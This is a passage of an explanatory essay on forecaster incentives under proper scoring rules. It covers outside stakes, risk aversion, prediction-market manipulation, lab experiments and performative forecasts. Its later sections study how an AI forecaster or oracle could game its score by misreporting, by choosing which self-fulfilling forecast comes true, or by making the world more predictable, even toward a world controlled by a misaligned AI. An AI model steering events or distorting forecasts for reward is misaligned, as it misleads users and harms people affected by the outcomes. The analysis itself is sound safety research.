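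Small distortions are often harmless. A distortion of 5 points doesn't matter if every decision that depends on the forecast would be the same at 0.70 and 0.75. If the same smooth incentive applies to every forecast under the Brier reward, all reports that aren't near 0 or 1 move by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. A user who knows the incentive can also subtract the shift, for example by reading a report of 0.75 under the first umbrella contract as a belief of 0.70. This correction fails for the threshold bonus, because a report of exactly 0.7 could come from any belief between 0.6 and 0.7.

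A small distortion can do substantial harm when the user's loss is proportional to the distortion and not to its square. This happens when a single decision is close to its threshold, as with the mayor, who can lose $1,000 on one ceremony even though she loses $50 on average. It also happens when someone adds up many forecasts with the same bias. Suppose a lender has 1,000 loans, each with a default probability of 0.01, and uses a forecaster with an outside reward of e = 0.01. Under the Brier reward, the forecaster reports 0.015 for each loan. The lender sets aside money for 15 defaults when it should expect 10, while the forecaster loses only 0.025 of expected score over all 1,000 forecasts. Independent errors would mostly cancel, but the total error from a shared bias grows in proportion to the number of loans. The problem is worse for rare events, because half a percentage point adds half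 again to a 1% risk.

An example from Wüthrich and colleagues shows how much the forecaster's stake can differ from the user's. A city plans to invest between $30 million and $130 million in flood barriers, and the amount rises in proportion to the average probability that 20 experts give for an extreme weather event. The city pays the experts by a quadratic rule from a budget of $5 million. One of the experts has ties to a construction company and earns $1,000 for every extra million dollars the city spends. The distortion formula implies that this expert will overstate the probability by 6 percentage points. The expert then gains $300 from the company and loses $150 in expected pay from the city, while the city spends an extra $300,000. If all 20 experts had the same ties, the city would spend an extra $6 million.

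Wüthrich and colleagues prove that no payment scheme with a finite budget can rule out this kind of manipulation unless the city ignores the reports altogether. When the outside incentives are small and the decision responds smoothly to the reports, the unavoidable worst-case error is proportional to the total size of those incentives divided by the budget. It also grows with the square of the decision's sensitivity to the reports, because a more sensitive decision gives each expert more to gain by misreporting and turns each misreport into a larger error.

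If the decision jumps at a threshold, the worst-case error does not shrink with the incentive. There are always beliefs at which the decision is off by at least a sixteenth of the jump, however small the incentive and however large the budget. But as the incentive shrinks, the beliefs at which a single expert can gain by tipping the decision lie closer to the threshold, so such cases become rarer, though each is as serious as before.

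### Traders with a stake in the price

If several people can revise a forecast, someone without an outside incentive may correct it. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao and colleagues analyse this possibility for a prediction market that runs on a scoring rule. Traders take turns replacing the market's current probability, and each earns the new probability's score minus the old one's. In their motivating example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses such a market to decide how many flu vaccines to buy. One of the traders is a vaccine manufacturer, which earns more if the final probability of a widespread flu season is high.

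The model has two traders, Alice and Bob, who each have private information. Alice trades first and has the outside stake. Bob trades second, has no outside stake, and tries to infer what Alice knows from her trade. In one worked example, Alice's outside payoff equals the final market probability, a large stake compared with those above. She believes 0.64 after good news and 0.54 after bad news. If Bob took her trades at face value, Alice could move the market to 0.64 after bad news, which would lose her 0.021 of expected log score but raise Bob's final probability, and so her outside payoff, by 0.1. Honest trading by Alice therefore cannot be an equilibrium, a situation in which neither trader gains by changing strategy.

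Bob can still learn the truth, because exaggerating lowers Alice's expected score more when her news is bad. With bad news, she would report at most about 0.747 to convince Bob that her news was good. With good news, she would go as high as 0.827. So when her news is good, she can move the market to 0.747, and Bob can believe this trade because she would gain nothing from it if her news were bad. Convincing him lowers her expected score by about 0.028. When her news is bad, she honestly reports 0.54. Her report after good news is more than 10 points too high, but Bob can work out her information from either report, so the final probability is correct.

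Chen and colleagues show that this works only if the highest report Alice would make with good news is at least as high as the highest she would make with bad news. This condition always holds when the two traders' information is independent. When it is not, Alice can have more to gain from deception after bad news than from being believed after good news, and then she does not reveal everything she knows in any equilibrium. Even when a fully revealing equilibrium exists, there can be others in which Alice sometimes makes the same trade after good news as after bad, so Bob cannot tell which she had.

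Bob must also know that Alice has a stake. If he knows only that she might have one, a move to 0.64 could mean that she has good news and no stake and is reporting honestly, or that she has bad news and a stake and is imitating that honest report. Chen and colleagues prove that when the stake is large enough for her to gain from the imitation, as in the worked example, no equilibrium lets Bob tell the two cases apart, however unlikely she is to have a stake.

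The evidence from actual markets is mixed. Chen and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter in which half the traders received a bonus for higher prices. The traders knew that some of them had the bonus, but not which ones. Those with the bonus tried to push prices up, but the others accepted trades at lower prices, and the market stayed as accurate as before. Chen and colleagues also report that in the 1999 Berlin state elections, a party emailed its members urging them to buy its contracts in a betting market to influence voters, and moved the price for a time. According to Wüthrich and colleagues, a 2025 study by Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi found that manipulated prices in prediction markets could persist for 60 days, especially in markets with few traders and little volume.

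So a market can undo a distortion if other traders suspect it, have information of their own, trade after the person with the stake, and expect to profit from correcting it. The score's flatness near an honest report makes the last condition harder to meet. In a market that uses the Brier reward, a trader who moves the price back to her own belief expects to earn the square of the distance. Her expected gain from correcting a 5-point distortion is 0.0025, and if her time and fees exceed that, she will leave the price where it is.

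## How do people report when they have a stake in the event or know the rewards?

A farmer whose crop needs rain has a stake in the weather. Her income from the harvest, unlike the payoff from the umbrella contract, depends on the rain and not on her forecast. If she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average income, her best report is still p, her actual probability of rain, because an extra income of Δ if it rains adds pΔ to her expected total whatever she reports. If she is risk-averse, meaning that an extra dollar is worth less to her the more she already has, the same stake lowers her report.

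Let u be her utility function, which gives the value she puts on each level of income. Its slope u′ is the value of one more dollar, which economists call marginal utility. She chooses the report r that maximises

p·u(Δ + S(r, 1)) + (1 − p)·u(S(r, 0))

As r increases, her reward if it rains grows at the rate (1 − r)G″(r), and her reward if it stays dry shrinks at the rate rG″(r). At the best report the gain and the loss in expected utility balance, and the curvature G″(r) cancels because it multiplies both. What remains is

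r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(income if it rains)/u′(income if it stays dry)

Her reported odds are her true odds times the ratio of marginal utilities. For a risk-neutral forecaster that ratio is 1.

Suppose the farmer will earn $20,000 in a wet season and $10,000 in a dry one, and has logarithmic utility, so an extra dollar is worth half as much to her in a wet season as in a dry one. She believes the chance of a wet season is 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3. A weather agency offers her $1 times the Brier reward, too little to affect her marginal utilities noticeably. She therefore halves her odds and reports 7 to 6, or a probability of 0.54.

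For that report, the agency pays her about 79 cents in a wet season and 71 cents in a dry one, compared with 91 and 51 for an honest report. Her expected payment falls by 2.6 cents, but she gets about 20 cents more in a dry season, when she is short of money.

In effect she is buying insurance, and the first part costs her almost nothing because the expected score is flat near the honest report. If she lowers her report from 0.70 to 0.69, she loses about 0.6 cents in a wet season and gains about 1.4 cents in a dry one. Weighted by her beliefs, the loss and the gain are each about 0.42 cents. A risk-averse person who can buy insurance at its expected cost always buys some, and it is available at that price near the honest report under every smooth proper rule with positive curvature.

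In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (1988; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999), Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler showed that a risk-averse forecaster with no stake in the event reports with less and less bias as the payments shrink towards zero. Bias caused by a stake remains even when the payments are tiny, as in the example of the farmer's $1 contract.

### Dice in Ouagadougou

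*Eliciting Beliefs* (Armantier and Treich, 2010) tested these effects on 301 current and former university students in Burkina Faso. Each subject considered 30 events involving two ten-sided dice, with probabilities from 3 to 90 per cent. For each event, they chose from a table of 149 pairs of payments, with one payment if the event happened and the other if it did not. The pairs came from the quadratic rule, so each corresponded to a reported probability. The experimenters then picked one event at random, rolled the dice and paid everyone according to their choice for that event.

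In the control group the largest payment was 4,000 CFA francs, about $9 at the time. Subjects overstated the probabilities of unlikely events and understated those of likely ones, with the crossover near 0.5. Risk-averse people would report this way, because a report of 0.5 pays 3,000 francs whatever the dice show.

Another group faced payments ten times as large, up to slightly more than a new graduate's average monthly salary, and their reports were even closer to 0.5. The odds formula allows for this, because higher pay makes a forecaster richer in both outcomes but also widens the gap between them. If her marginal utility is a power of her income, such as 1/x², multiplying both payments by ten leaves the ratio of her marginal utilities in the two outcomes unchanged, so her report stays the same. Armantier and Treich had used this case, called constant relative risk aversion, to predict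 that higher pay would make no difference.

The ratio does change if she also takes her savings into account. For a forecaster with logarithmic utility, $100 in savings and a belief of 0.8, the best report is about 0.79 if the agency pays her $10 times the Brier reward. If it pays $100 times the Brier reward, her best report is about 0.75, because the gap between the two payments is now large relative to her total wealth. But Armantier and Treich show that for some utility functions, lower pay increases the bias over part of the range.

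Subjects in a third group imagined the large payments but received a flat 3,000 francs. Their reports were less biased on average than the control group's, but noisier, with more errors in ranking the events. They still leaned towards 0.5. No real money depended on their choices, so risk aversion cannot be the whole explanation. The bias in most groups was also larger when the probability was harder to work out, for example when subjects had to add the two dice, possibly because subjects who are unsure of the right number stay near the middle.

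Two more groups had a stake in the event. One received a bonus of 2,000 francs if it happened, and the other received 8,000. With the smaller bonus, a subject could guarantee herself 3,750 francs by reporting 0.25, so the theory predicts that risk-averse subjects would shade their reports towards 0.25 instead of 0.5. With the larger bonus, no report gives the same income whether or not the event happens, and the theory predicts that every report will be too low. Subjects lowered their reports for most events with a probability above 25 per cent, and lowered them further when the bonus was larger. But the shifts were smaller than predicted, and reports for the least likely events were similar to the control group's.

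The last two groups could hedge. Each subject received 2,000 francs and could bet any part of it on the event, and a winning bet paid back double or quadruple the amount bet. Betting and reporting both move money between the two outcomes. Raising the report r slightly gains (1 − r)/r francs if the event happens for every franc it loses if the event does not. A winning bet gains k francs for every franc bet, where k is 1 or 3. If these rates differ, a subject can change both her bet and her report in a way that leaves her with more money in either outcome. A subject who bets only part of her money should therefore report exactly 1/(1 + k), which is 0.5 or 0.25, over a whole range of beliefs, so her report doesn't show which of those beliefs she holds.

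No group followed this prediction exactly. Subjects bet something even on unlikely events and did not bet everything even on likely ones. But they hedged their bets by reporting lower probabilities than the control group for most events that were more than 60 per cent likely, and the more they bet on an event, the more biased their report tended to be.

Armantier and Treich (2013) question whether proper scoring rules can recover honest beliefs in ordinary decision-making. An expert's stake in the stock market or in her own industry is usually far larger than any payment for a forecast, and the person asking for the forecast usually cannot see that stake. But Armantier and Treich paid their participants more than most laboratory experiments do, so risk aversion may matter less in a typical study.

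### Showing people the rewards

Economists have tried to stop risk aversion from distorting reports by changing the reward. Under the binarized scoring rule, which Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui introduced in 2013, the Brier reward is a forecaster's probability of winning a fixed prize. Since she either wins the prize or doesn't, her expected utility rises linearly with her chance of winning, however much she dislikes risk. So if she has no other stake in the event, she does best by reporting honestly.

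In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested how information about the rewards affects what people report. They showed students in Pittsburgh a red urn and a blue urn, told them the probability that a random draw would select the red one, and asked how likely it was that the red urn had been selected. At this stage, the students only had to repeat the number on the screen. They could win $8, and everyone read that an accurate guess gave the best chance of winning it. Each treatment had about 60 students, and the treatments differed only in what else the students learned about the rewards.

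The table shows the percentage of reports that differed from the stated probability. The last column shows the percentage of all reports that were errors between the stated probability and 0.5, excluding cases where the stated probability was 0.5.

| What participants learned | All probabilities | Probability of 0.5 | Other probabilities | Errors towards 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No details of the rewards | 21.7 | 23.7 | 20.3 | 5.8 |
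| Verbal description of the payment rule | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 |
| Chances of winning, with a calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 |
| Chances of winning | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 |

Participants who saw their chances of winning for each possible report made false reports about twice as often as those who saw no numbers. False reports were off by about 17 percentage points on average, so they were not accidental misclicks. Only 15 per cent of participants who saw the numbers gave the right answer in all ten rounds, compared with half of those who saw none.

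In a further treatment, participants began without numbers describing the rewards, but learned after each round what chance of a reward their reports had earned. False reports rose from 21.7 per cent of the total in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two. For probabilities other than 0.5, errors towards the centre rose from 3.1 to 8.7 per cent of reports, and errors towards the nearer extreme rose from 15.4 to 27.5 per cent. Danz and colleagues take the overall rise as more evidence that knowing the rewards draws people towards the centre, but their figures support only part of that claim.

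The researchers then removed the forecasting task. They offered 162 participants a menu of eleven pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket, and told them that the red ticket would count with a probability of 20 or 30 per cent. Each pair gave the same chances of winning as a report under the binarized rule, but nobody told participants which pair was best. Most did not choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning. When the red ticket's probability was 20 per cent, about half chose a pair with more equal chances than the best one, and a fifth chose a pair with less equal chances.

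Danz and colleagues also found that these errors can change a study's conclusions. They repeated an earlier experiment on men's and women's willingness to compete at arithmetic. When participants did not see the numbers, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than equally good women did. The gap was only 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when participants saw the numbers.

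### How much does flatness explain?

A participant who knows that the chance of the red urn is 0.8 but reports 0.7 lowers her overall chance of winning from 84 to 83 per cent. This costs her 8 cents if the guess counts for payment, or about half a cent in expectation, since each guess had a one in fifteen chance of counting. But her chance of winning if the urn is blue rises from 36 to 51 per cent, while her chance if it is red falls only from 96 to 91. Because the expected loss is so small, even a weak preference for more equal chances can outweigh the incentive to be honest.

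But flatness doesn't explain why errors go one way, since the Brier loss is the same in both directions. The penalty for errors also wasn't always small. Some participants said afterwards that they had stayed at 50 per cent because it gave them a 75 per cent chance of the prize whichever urn came up. When the stated probability was 0.8, that choice lowered their chance of winning by 9 percentage points.

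Danz and colleagues attribute about 38 per cent of the false reports for probabilities other than 0.5 to confusion about the task, since that share remained when participants saw no numbers. They attribute another quarter to difficulty in combining the two chances into one, because the calculator that did this for participants reduced false reports by about that much. That leaves 37 per cent for other responses to the rewards, such as hedging. The split is rough, and the calculator's effect was only marginally significant. Ordinary risk aversion seems an unlikely cause, because participants' choices in separate gambles did not predict their false reports.

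A newer comparison also suggests that flatness is not the main cause of errors. *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online* (Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, 2026) compared the binarized rule with the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism and with unpaid introspection, which means simply asking people for their beliefs. In the usual form of the mechanism, a computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is above the participant's report, she wins the prize with that probability. Otherwise, she wins if the event happens. A misreport of size d lowers her chance of winning by d²/2, half as much as under the binarized rule. If flatness were the main cause of errors, this mechanism should therefore do worse than the binarized rule for the same prize. The study found that it did better, although both paid methods were less accurate than unpaid introspection.

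Both mechanisms also took participants more time and effort. According to the research centre's summary, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, people with good numerical skills made fewer errors under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism but not under the binarized rule.

These results don't show that paying forecasters is generally a mistake. Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which paid methods outperformed unpaid ones. Payment also has less chance to help when an experiment supplies the probability, because participants have nothing to investigate. A forecaster who must gather evidence may work harder for a reward. Danz and colleagues also tried a harder task, in which participants revised their estimates after seeing balls from the chosen urn. Even then, 33 per cent of reports were more than 15 points from the correct answer when participants saw the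 rewards, compared with 25 to 28 per cent in most other conditions.

### Competing for a single prize

A contest with one prize gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Even if the organiser ranks the entries with a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who wants the prize needs to beat the others, and an honest report may not give her the best chance of doing so. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) models forecasters who care about both their score and how they rank against a rival. It finds that they should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than the ones they believe.

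Suppose two forecasters each report a probability of rain, and the one with the higher Brier reward wins a prize. Ann believes the chance of rain is 0.8. She thinks her rival's report is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whether or not it rains. If Ann reports r, she wins with probability r if it rains, because her report must then be the higher of the two, and with probability 1 − r if it stays dry, because it must then be the lower. Reporting her true belief of 0.8 gives her a 68 per cent chance of winning and reporting 1 gives her 80 per cent, so if she cares only about the prize, she reports 1.

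If she also earns the Brier reward and the prize is worth 0.1 on the same scale, her best report under the distortion formula is 0.83. With a belief of 0.5 she would report honestly, and with a belief of 0.2 she would report 0.17. A decision maker who understands the contest can partly correct for this distortion, and Lichtendahl and Winkler show how to revise a probability after hearing from competitive forecasters.

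### What carries over to AI systems

Human risk aversion may not carry over to AI forecasters. If training raises a model's average score regardless of how widely the scores vary, the model gains nothing by accepting a lower average for less variation. The confusion that Danz and colleagues found may not carry over either, since a system that calculates expected scores correctly can combine two probabilities. A language model might still imitate the hedging in human writing, but it would have learned this from text rather than from its own rewards.

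The payoffs have the same shape whether the forecaster is a student or a neural network. A developer can accidentally recreate risk aversion by transforming the score before using it. If training maximises the average square root of the Brier reward, the odds formula applies with the square root as the utility function, and the best report for a belief of 0.8 is about 0.74. A developer who tests several models on a few questions and keeps only the top scorer is running a contest, which can favour exaggerated forecasts.

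An AI system that maximises expected total reward is risk-neutral about that reward, so a stake in the event alone gives it no reason to misreport. As with the farmer, this holds only if the report cannot change the event's probability.

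## What happens when the forecast changes the probability of the event?

A newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a local bank will suffer a run. The readers keep their savings there, and the forecast affects how many of them withdraw their money. The forecast is performative, meaning that it changes the probability of the event it is about. Oesterheld and colleagues use this example and describe the readers' reaction with a function f. If the system reports r, the probability of a run becomes

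f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

A report of 0.3 makes the probability of the event 0.246, and a report of 0.7 makes it 0.718. The reports 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are fixed points, which means each equals the probability that results from reporting it. The forecaster no longer has a single belief to report, because its belief depends on what it reports. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore count a report as honest if it is a fixed point.

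According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked in 1954 when a public prediction could still come true despite changing events. They and Herbert Simon found that at least one such prediction exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. Simon plotted the outcome f(r) against the forecast r. The curve starts on or above the diagonal at r = 0 and ends on or below it at r = 1, so if it is continuous it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the outcome equals the forecast.

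If the response jumps, there may be no fixed point. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 0.5. The cases are certain to come unless distancing prevents them, so any report above 0.5 makes their probability 0 and any other report makes it 1. Under the Brier reward, the forecaster's best report is 0.5, even though she knows that the cases will then come.

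Social events can be predictable despite such jumps. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) does not assume that outcomes respond smoothly to forecasts. It uses methods from online calibration, which keep a sequence of forecasts in line with observed frequencies, to find predictors that influence social outcomes and also predict them rigorously.

### Why the score rewards influence

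Suppose a forecaster publishes the chance that a theatre will raise enough money to open. Donors read her forecast, and every extra ten points on it brings in enough money to raise the chance by one point. If she reports 0.7, the chance is exactly 0.7:

f(r) = 0.7 + 0.1(r − 0.7)

The influence slope, f′(r), is the change in the event's probability per unit change in the report. Here it is 0.1. The forecaster earns the Brier reward and has no other stake in whether the theatre opens.

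If she reports 0.7, her expected score is 0.79. If she reports 0.71, the chance of the event rises to 0.701, so her report is 0.009 too high. This error lowers her expected score by only 0.00008, because the expected score is nearly flat around an honest report. But an event with a probability of 0.701 is slightly more predictable than one with a probability of 0.7, so the expected score for an honest report is 0.0004 higher. Overall, reporting 0.71 raises her expected score by 0.00032.

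For any smooth rule, her expected score is

G(r) + G′(r)(f(r) − r)

As r increases, this changes at the rate G″(r)(f(r) − r) + f′(r)G′(r). At the best report, if it lies strictly between 0 and 1, the rate is zero, so

r − f(r) = f′(r)·G′(r)/G″(r)

The left side is the report's error relative to the probability that the report brings about. The formula resembles the one for an outside reward, with f′(r)G′(r) in place of e·h′(r), but here the incentive comes from the forecaster's own score. G′(r) is the difference between her score if the event happens and her score if it doesn't, which under the Brier reward is 0.91 − 0.51 = 0.4 for a report of 0.7. Reporting 0.7 therefore gives her a stake in the theatre's opening, and she can influence whether it opens.

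*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the online post that grew into Oesterheld and colleagues' paper, explains this by analogy with a betting market. A trader who has bought many contracts that pay out if a candidate wins may buy more at a loss if doing so improves the candidate's chances. Under the Brier reward, a forecaster who raises her report from 0.5 to 0.7 is in effect buying 0.4 contracts that each pay 1 if the theatre opens. If she then raises it to 0.71, she buys another 0.02 contracts for slightly more than they are worth, but the higher report adds 0.001 to the value of each contract she already holds.

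For the Brier reward, G′(r)/G″(r) is r − 0.5. Solving the formula for the theatre gives a best report of 0.725, which makes the true probability 0.7025. The report is 2.25 percentage points too high, and the forecaster's expected score rises from 0.79 to 0.7905. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) solves the same case for any straight-line response. With a fixed point p and an influence slope a below 0.5, the best report is p + a(2p − 1)/(2 − 4a). If this falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the best report is the nearest limit. The table shows the results for a fixed point of 0.7.

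| Influence slope | Best report | Resulting probability | Error in the report, in points | Gain in expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.702 | 0.70002 | 0.2 | 0.000004 |
| 0.05 | 0.711 | 0.7006 | 1.1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.7025 | 2.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.745 | 10.5 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.85 | 15 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.97 | 3 | 0.18 |

When the influence slope is small, the error in the forecast is first-order in the slope, so halving the slope roughly halves the error. The gain in score and the change in the theatre's actual prospects are second-order, so halving the slope cuts them to about a quarter. A forecaster with little influence therefore misstates the probability by much more than she changes it. But at a slope of 0.9, the donors raise the probability by 27 points, so her report of 1 is only 3 points too high.

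The error can also go the other way. Chan considers an election in which a confident forecast of victory keeps the favourite's supporters at home. In one version of the model, a forecast of 0.5 gives the favourite a 0.7 chance of winning, and more confident forecasts pull that chance towards 0.5. The fixed point is about 0.675. The forecaster maximises her expected Brier reward by reporting 0.648, which makes the true probability 0.683. She understates the favourite's chances because a more confident forecast would make the race harder to predict.

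Chan also lets the user audit the forecaster. The expected penalty grows with the square of the distance between her report and the original probability. Auditing reduces the error, but no finite penalty removes it, because the penalty, like the scoring rule, has zero slope at the honest report.

If the forecaster has an outside stake in the event, it adds to the stake her score creates. Promising her 0.1 if the theatre opens would raise her best report from 0.725 to about 0.731.

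### How common and how large are the errors?

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem entirely. For every such rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response whose only fixed point is that probability, but under which another report scores higher.

The proof starts from an extreme case in which the event's probability always equals the report, f(r) = r. The forecaster's expected score is then G(r), and because G is strictly convex, some other report scores higher than the chosen fixed point. The proof then changes f very slightly, so that only the chosen probability is still a fixed point. The better report is now a little inaccurate, but its expected score has hardly changed. With the Brier reward, a fixed point of 0.7 and an influence slope of 0.98, a report of 1 makes the true probability 0.994. Its expected score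 is also 0.994, compared with 0.79 for the fixed point.

They also show that best reports are almost never fixed points. If a best report is a fixed point, the left side of the formula is zero, so f′(r) or G′(r) must also be zero. Under the Brier and log scores, G′(r) is zero only at 0.5. If the response curve is drawn at random from a suitably varied family of smooth curves, the probability that either derivative is zero at a fixed point is zero.

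This theorem covers only reports strictly between 0 and 1, and it assumes that the forecast has some influence on the event. It also sets no minimum size for the error. If the influence slope in the theatre example were 0.0001, the best report would differ from the fixed point by only 0.002 percentage points.

Their bound on the error follows from the same formula. If the influence slope stays between −L and L, the error is at most L times the largest value of |G′(r)/G″(r)|. The bound also holds when the best report is 0 or 1. For events with more than two outcomes, they prove a similar bound using the length of G's gradient and G's smallest curvature.

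Oesterheld and colleagues state their bounds as L2 distances, meaning straight-line distances between lists of probabilities. With two outcomes, a report that is d too high for one outcome is d too low for the other, so the L2 distance is √2 times d. In terms of d, their Brier bound of about 0.71L becomes L/2, and their log-score bound of 0.316L becomes about 0.22L. If L is less than 1, the response has only one fixed point, and the report's distance from it is at most the error bound divided by 1 − L.

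| Largest influence slope | Brier: error | Brier: distance from fixed point | Log: error | Log: distance from fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 points | 2.6 points | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1 | 5 points | 5.6 points | 2.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.25 | 12.5 points | 16.7 points | 5.6 points | 7.5 points |
| 0.5 | 25 points | 50 points | 11.2 points | 22.4 points |

Oesterheld and colleagues construct exponential scoring rules that make the bound arbitrarily small when there are two outcomes, but they prove that no scoring rule can do this for three outcomes.

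In the worst case, the Brier reward leads the forecaster to claim certainty falsely. If the influence slope is 0.1 and the fixed point is about 0.944, her best report is 1, although the event then has a 5 per cent chance of not happening. Under the log score, her best report would be about 0.958, and the true probability would be 0.946.

But even the log score can produce large relative errors for rare events. With the same slope and a fixed point of 0.01, the best report is about 0.0064, which makes the true probability 0.0096, so the forecaster understates the risk by a third. Under the Brier reward she would report zero, and the true probability would be 0.009.

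### What the simulations found

Oesterheld and colleagues calculated the best reports under the Brier reward for straight-line responses with two outcomes, varying the fixed point and the influence slope. The largest error they found matched the bound for slopes up to 0.5. It fell for steeper slopes because reports cannot go beyond 0 or 1 and a steeper response brings the true probability closer to the report. The log score gave the same pattern, with smaller errors.

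They then simulated forecasts with five outcomes. In each run, a random matrix converted the five reported probabilities into the five true ones, and the computer searched for the report with the highest expected Brier score. They generated 1,000 matrices and abandoned 52 runs that had not finished within two minutes, leaving 948.

| L2 distance from the best report to | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
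|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true probabilities | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| The fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

At the mean L2 distance of 0.100, the worst of the five reported probabilities is off by between 5 and 9 percentage points, depending on how the error is spread among them.

The bound based only on the forecaster's influence was usually loose, exceeding the actual error by 0.40 on average. A bound that also used the report's distance from equal probabilities exceeded the error by an average of 0.06, but a user can calculate it only after seeing the report. The error was also more closely correlated with the fixed point's distance from equal probabilities than with the strength of the influence. A forecaster has more to gain from influence when the outcomes are already unequally likely, because her score then depends more on which one occurs.

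The random matrices gave the forecaster a great deal of influence, so these figures don't estimate how inaccurate a real AI forecaster would be. The average strength of influence, which is the five-outcome counterpart of the slope, works out to about 0.56 from the published regression line. A single forecast about the weather has no influence on it, and one about a large election may have very little. The post points out that an AI system's influence could accumulate over many forecasts, and that real responses are likely to be highly nonlinear.

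A toy model can show that an incentive exists, its direction and how it grows with the forecast's influence. To predict the error in a particular forecast, we would also need to know how the event's probability responds to reports in the relevant range, and have evidence that the forecaster knows this and chooses reports to maximise its expected score. A system trained by a method that treats each outcome as given may instead settle on fixed points, where the report equals the probability that results from it.

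### Choosing which forecast comes true

In the bank-run example, the report's inaccuracy is a smaller problem than its effect on the probability of a run. Under the Brier reward, the AI system does best to report that a run is certain. That report raises the probability to 0.946, so it is only about 5 points too high, but if the system had reported 0.1, the probability would have been 0.1. The log score leads to much the same result, with a best report of about 0.97 and a true probability of 0.94.

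Forcing the system to be accurate would not solve this. If it could report only fixed points, its expected Brier score would be 0.91 at 0.1, 0.76 at 0.6 and 0.91 at 0.9. It would avoid 0.6 but have no incentive to prefer the calm outcome to the run. If the highest fixed point were 0.92 instead of 0.9, the system would score best by choosing the forecast that makes a run likely. That forecast would also pass a later calibration check, because banks that received it would suffer runs 92 per cent of the time.

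Because G is convex, the best-scoring fixed point is always the lowest or the highest. The post proves that rules that treat the two outcomes symmetrically, such as the Brier and log scores, favour the fixed point furthest from 0.5. No strictly proper rule can make a forecaster indifferent among all possible fixed points. That would require G to be flat, and without curvature in G the rule would not penalise misreports.

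Asymmetric rules can favour a particular outcome. One of the post's examples is the rule with G(p) = p², which equals the Brier reward with 1 deducted whenever the event doesn't happen. If the forecast has no influence on the event, the deduction doesn't change the best report. In the bank-run example, it lowers the expected score at the fixed point of 0.1 from 0.91 to 0.01, but the score at 0.9 only falls to 0.81, so the rule favours a run. Deducting 1 when a run does happen would favour the calm outcome instead. A developer could use such an adjustment to steer the choice, but would first have to decide which outcome is better, and the forecasting problem doesn't settle that. Boeken and colleagues observe that a correct forecast need not lead to a desirable outcome.

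A forecaster can choose among fixed points only when its influence is strong. Between any two fixed points, the event's probability rises by exactly as much as the report, so the influence slope must be at least 1 somewhere between them. But a forecaster can still steer events when there is only one fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a response with a single fixed point at 0.8 and a slope of 0.97 below it. A report of 0 lowers the event's probability by almost 78 points, to 0.024, so the report is off by only 2.4 points. Its expected Brier reward is 0.976, compared with 0.84 at the fixed point.

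The main risk the post raises about an oracle AI is that it could maximise its score by making the world more predictable. The post argues that the most predictable worlds are more likely to be ones in which people are dead or under the control of a misaligned AI. The toy model shows that a system would score better by bringing about such a world if its forecasts were influential enough, but it doesn't show that a real system could do this.

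Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, argues that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them, so developers should remove its choice of answer rather than its influence. In one example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be accurate if announced. If the oracle picks one of these numbers, it makes a decision about her company on grounds that she didn't give in her question.

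Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, chosen by a rule that its designers fix in advance. The rule selects the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that could result if people adopted any part of it as the answer. For simple questions, where answers are intervals, and under a mild assumption about how people react, one end of the interval is the probability if the oracle gives no answer. The other end is the fixed point reached by repeatedly announcing the latest probability and asking again. If the probability of a bank run were 0.3 without a forecast, the interval would run from 0.1 to 0.3, and if it were 0.65, from 0.65 to 0.9.

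This takes the choice away from the oracle, but the answer is less precise than a single number. The answer may also leave out some fixed points, so Heitzig offers a variant that includes them all. Heitzig also notes that it is hard to design a proper scoring rule that elicits an honest set of probabilities.

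## What happens when the forecaster also cares about later rewards?

A forecast that doesn't affect its own event can still affect the forecaster's later rewards. Suppose a forecaster reports the chance that it will rain on Monday, and on every later day she forecasts whether the town's reservoir will stay above its drought level. If she reports a high chance of rain, farmers use less water. This doesn't change whether it rains on Monday, but it leaves slightly more water in the reservoir, which makes her later forecasts slightly easier to get right.

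Suppose the reservoir has a 0.7 chance of staying above the level each day. An honest forecast then has an expected Brier reward of 0.79, and each percentage point added to that chance raises the expected reward by about 0.004. If a rain report 10 percentage points higher adds 0.05 percentage points to the chance on each later day, it raises each later reward by 0.0002. This is an increase of 0.002 per unit of report, written v′ below.

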